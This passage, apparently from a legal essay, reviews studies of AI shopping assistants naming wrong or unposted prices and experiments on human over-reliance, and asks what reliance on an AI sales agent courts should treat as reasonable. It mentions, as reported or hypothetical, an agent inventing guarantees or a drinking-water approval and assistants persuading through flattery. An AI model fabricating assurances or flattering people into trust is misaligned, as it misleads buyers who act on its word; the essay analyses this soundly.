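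BeSeenByAI then took 136 websites that showed no price anywhere and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, all with web search, what each brand cost. The assistants still named a price in about 78.5% of their responses, compared with 96.7% for 50 pages that did show one.

A price that the seller never posted is not necessarily false. About a third of the answers did not cite the brand's own website, and many outside citations led to review and comparison sites, which may have had correct information. Where the answers could be compared, the assistants gave different figures for 39.2% of the sites. The researchers checked all 38 of these cases by hand:

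| What the researchers found | Cases |
|---|---|
| Different plans or billing periods | 17 |
| A wrong figure for the right company | 10 |
| A different business with the same name | 6 |
| Effectively the same figure | 4 |
| An error in the researchers' own data | 1 |

So only 16 of the 38 cases were clear errors by an assistant. If the 38 cases make up the 39.2%, the researchers compared about 97 sites and found clear errors for about one in six. The true rate could be higher, because assistants can also agree on a wrong price. The study was run only once, and BeSeenByAI sells a remedy for the problem it describes.

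Other tests suggest the same thing but are no more conclusive. Search Engine Journal's *AI Agents Are Failing To Read B2B Pricing, Study Warns* reports that the company Siteline had a Claude agent research 100 business software products. When the agent could not read the official prices, it often used other websites that may have been out of date. AIBuilder Marketplace's *8 of 17 AI answers quoted a price we could not find* (2026) compared AI answers about business software with the sellers' pricing pages from the same morning. AIBuilder Marketplace notes that a price missing from that page may still be correct, for example because it applies in another region.

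*Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (The News International, 2026) describes a larger and more direct test of errors by Product.ai, a company that checks product claims. Product.ai asked free and paid versions of four assistants 220 shopping questions, five times each. Of the 913 price answers that could be verified, 85% matched the current listed price, and the wrong ones were off by a median of $300.

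In the same research, Product.ai found at least one repeated factual conflict for 86% of the questions. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, reported this under a headline saying that the assistants were wrong 86% of the time. The headline is wrong, because a question with some 40 answers can produce a conflict even if most of them are right. Cawley also quotes a more useful finding, that there was "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong". If the same is true of sellers' agents, knowledgeable buyers should be able to spot many of the errors. But a price $300 too low for a laptop may look like an ordinary sale to someone who seldom buys one.

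The shopping assistants' 15% error rate does not apply to the pump supplier's own agent, which may have direct access to the price list. But the research is relevant to what a buyer should have known. Suppose the property manager asks a shopping assistant what such pumps cost, and it wrongly answers €95. The supplier's €90 quotation will then look normal, and the manager, having checked, has less reason to suspect a mistake, although a careful buyer would have opened the page the €95 supposedly came from.

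Surveys suggest that many shoppers look for a second source. *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) reports that most consumers verify an assistant's recommendations before buying, especially for expensive or health-related products. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports that consumers reject about six in ten of the products that assistants suggest, though taste may be as much the reason as distrust. However, in an Adobe survey of 5,000 consumers, 77% of those who had used AI for online shopping felt more confident about their purchase.

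Shoppers may not check an AI's claims against the best source. In a survey by Rithum, an e-commerce software company, 28% named search engines as the place where they verify what an AI tells them, and only 5% named the websites of retailers and brands. Independent reviews are a sensible source on a product's quality, but the supplier's own price list is much better evidence of the price at which it is willing to sell.

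### Promises, bargaining and the limits of laboratory tasks

None of these studies measured whether people treat an AI agent's promise as binding, or whether they bargain differently with an agent than with a person. The trust experiments are about whether people accept information, such as a statement that two carts have the same speed after a collision. Accepting that statement doesn't show whether a person thinks a supplier must honour a five-year guarantee.

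Some customers take an agent's offers seriously, as the owner of the BMW did, while others just play with it, like the customer who "bought" a Chevrolet for $1. These stories don't show how common each attitude is, since journalists and companies report the unusual cases.

A direct experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could show buyers the same written five-year guarantee, attributed to a sales manager, an AI agent, or an AI agent whose authority the seller had confirmed. They could ask whether the seller has to honour it, and also offer the buyers a separate guarantee for a small payment. Buyers who said the agent's promise was binding but paid for the separate guarantee would not have relied on the promise.

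A similar study of bargaining would have a person and an AI agent use the same messages and the same minimum price. It could test whether customers make lower opening offers to an agent, invent more competing quotes, or keep asking for longer because they don't have to worry about annoying anyone. The results could help courts distinguish ordinary haggling from manipulation.

The existing tasks also differ from real dealings in what people stand to gain. Students in Jones and colleagues' experiments had no reason to think that the advisor would profit from their answer, while buyers know that a supplier wants to sell. This should make buyers more sceptical of claims about quality. A wrong price in their favour makes them less sceptical, because they gain if it turns out to be binding. Participants answering questions about colliding carts have no such reason to hope that the advisor is wrong.

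Real buyers can also take a break, ask a colleague or call the supplier. The students had at most five minutes for each conversation and were not supposed to use outside sources. Their over-reliance shows how hard it is to judge a message from its wording, but companies would probably install 100 pumps because of a single message less often than the students' results suggest.

### From what people do to what they may reasonably do

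A court can interpret "reasonable reliance" descriptively, asking whether most people in the recipient's position would have relied, or normatively, asking whether the recipient was entitled to rely given the burden of checking, the possible harm and the other side's interests. Experiments measure behaviour, so they can show whether most people would rely but not whether they are entitled to.

There are good reasons for a legal standard to follow ordinary behaviour. A company that puts an agent on its website chooses its audience and can test how customers understand the agent's messages. If nearly all of them take "your discount is confirmed" as final, the company has little basis to object that a more suspicious reader would have asked for written approval. A standard that few people meet also gives customers little practical guidance, and it lets companies profit from trust that the law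 then treats as unreasonable.

Evidence about behaviour would also improve on the guesswork in the Aesthetify, Google and Walters cases. An experiment in which a few hundred customers use the actual chat window could test what courts assume about readers of AI output. Courts would still have to check who took part, because students or people who complete surveys for money may not resemble a company's customers.

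However, people often trust messages for bad reasons. Steyvers and colleagues' participants were more confident in longer explanations, and Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. An invented guarantee should not be considered more reasonable to believe because the agent explained it at length and complimented the buyer. Similarly, a buyer who has received four wrong delivery dates from an agent should not plan a building project around the fifth, even though most participants in a laboratory study might.

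A purely descriptive standard could also harm recipients. If a survey showed that most customers distrusted chatbots, a company with a very accurate chatbot could argue that relying on it is unreasonable, while keeping the sales from customers who did. Public attitudes also change with the technology, and by the time a court hears a case, the experiments may concern models no longer in use.

Whether people act on an agent's promise also depends partly on whether they think they can enforce it. If courts refused to protect reliance because people were cautious, the refusal would give people a reason to stay cautious.

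The evidence is best used to limit what courts demand of recipients. Since people can barely tell right answers from wrong ones by their wording, a court should not expect the property manager to detect from the agent's tone that a drinking-water approval is invented. But when a specific sign points to an error, a court can fairly expect an easy check, such as a phone call to the supplier, even if many buyers would not bother.

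Behaviour is especially poor evidence of what people know. If 100 dealers in an experiment received the €90 quotation and only 20 asked whether it was right, the other 80 might not have noticed the error, or might have noticed it and kept quiet in the hope of getting cheap pumps. On a descriptive standard, silence would look normal in both cases, but the law on snapping up treats them very differently. Researchers would therefore have to ask the dealers separately what they thought the supplier intended, and reward accurate answers.

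### Experts, consumers and repeat customers

People who are sure of their own answer follow an AI less. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 27 participants whose answers had differed from the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer in 81.8% of cases when they had been least confident in their own, and in 35.9% when they had been most confident. This fits the usual legal view that a dealer who knows the market is more likely than a property manager to question a strange price.

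*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice that they should have accepted. An overconfident dealer with 20 years' experience might likewise dismiss an agent's correct warning that a new pump model doesn't fit old pipes. If the dealer then complains about the pumps, the court should consider what an experienced dealer ought to have understood, not how confident this dealer was.

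Consumers need more protection mainly because they have less to compare a message with. A homeowner who buys one pump in ten years has no earlier invoice and no trade contacts, and may not know that pumps for drinking water need approval. A court that held this buyer to an expert standard would expect them to notice things people learn only from experience. But a court can still expect a consumer to notice that an order summary contradicts the chat.

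For repeat customers, the results on feedback are probably the most useful. If the dealer has placed 50 orders through the supplier's agent and each invoice matched the quotation, the dealer has good grounds for trusting an ordinary price, but good grounds for asking more often if five invoices did not match. A court can reasonably expect the dealer to have learned from these transactions, because the feedback was quick and clear.

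The dealer learns almost nothing from the same 50 orders about whether the agent's statements on drinking water are true. An error in those statements may be discovered only at an inspection years later, or never. Without feedback, participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments did not become more cautious towards an assistant that was always wrong. A court should not assume that an experienced customer would have done better just because the two companies had traded for a long time.
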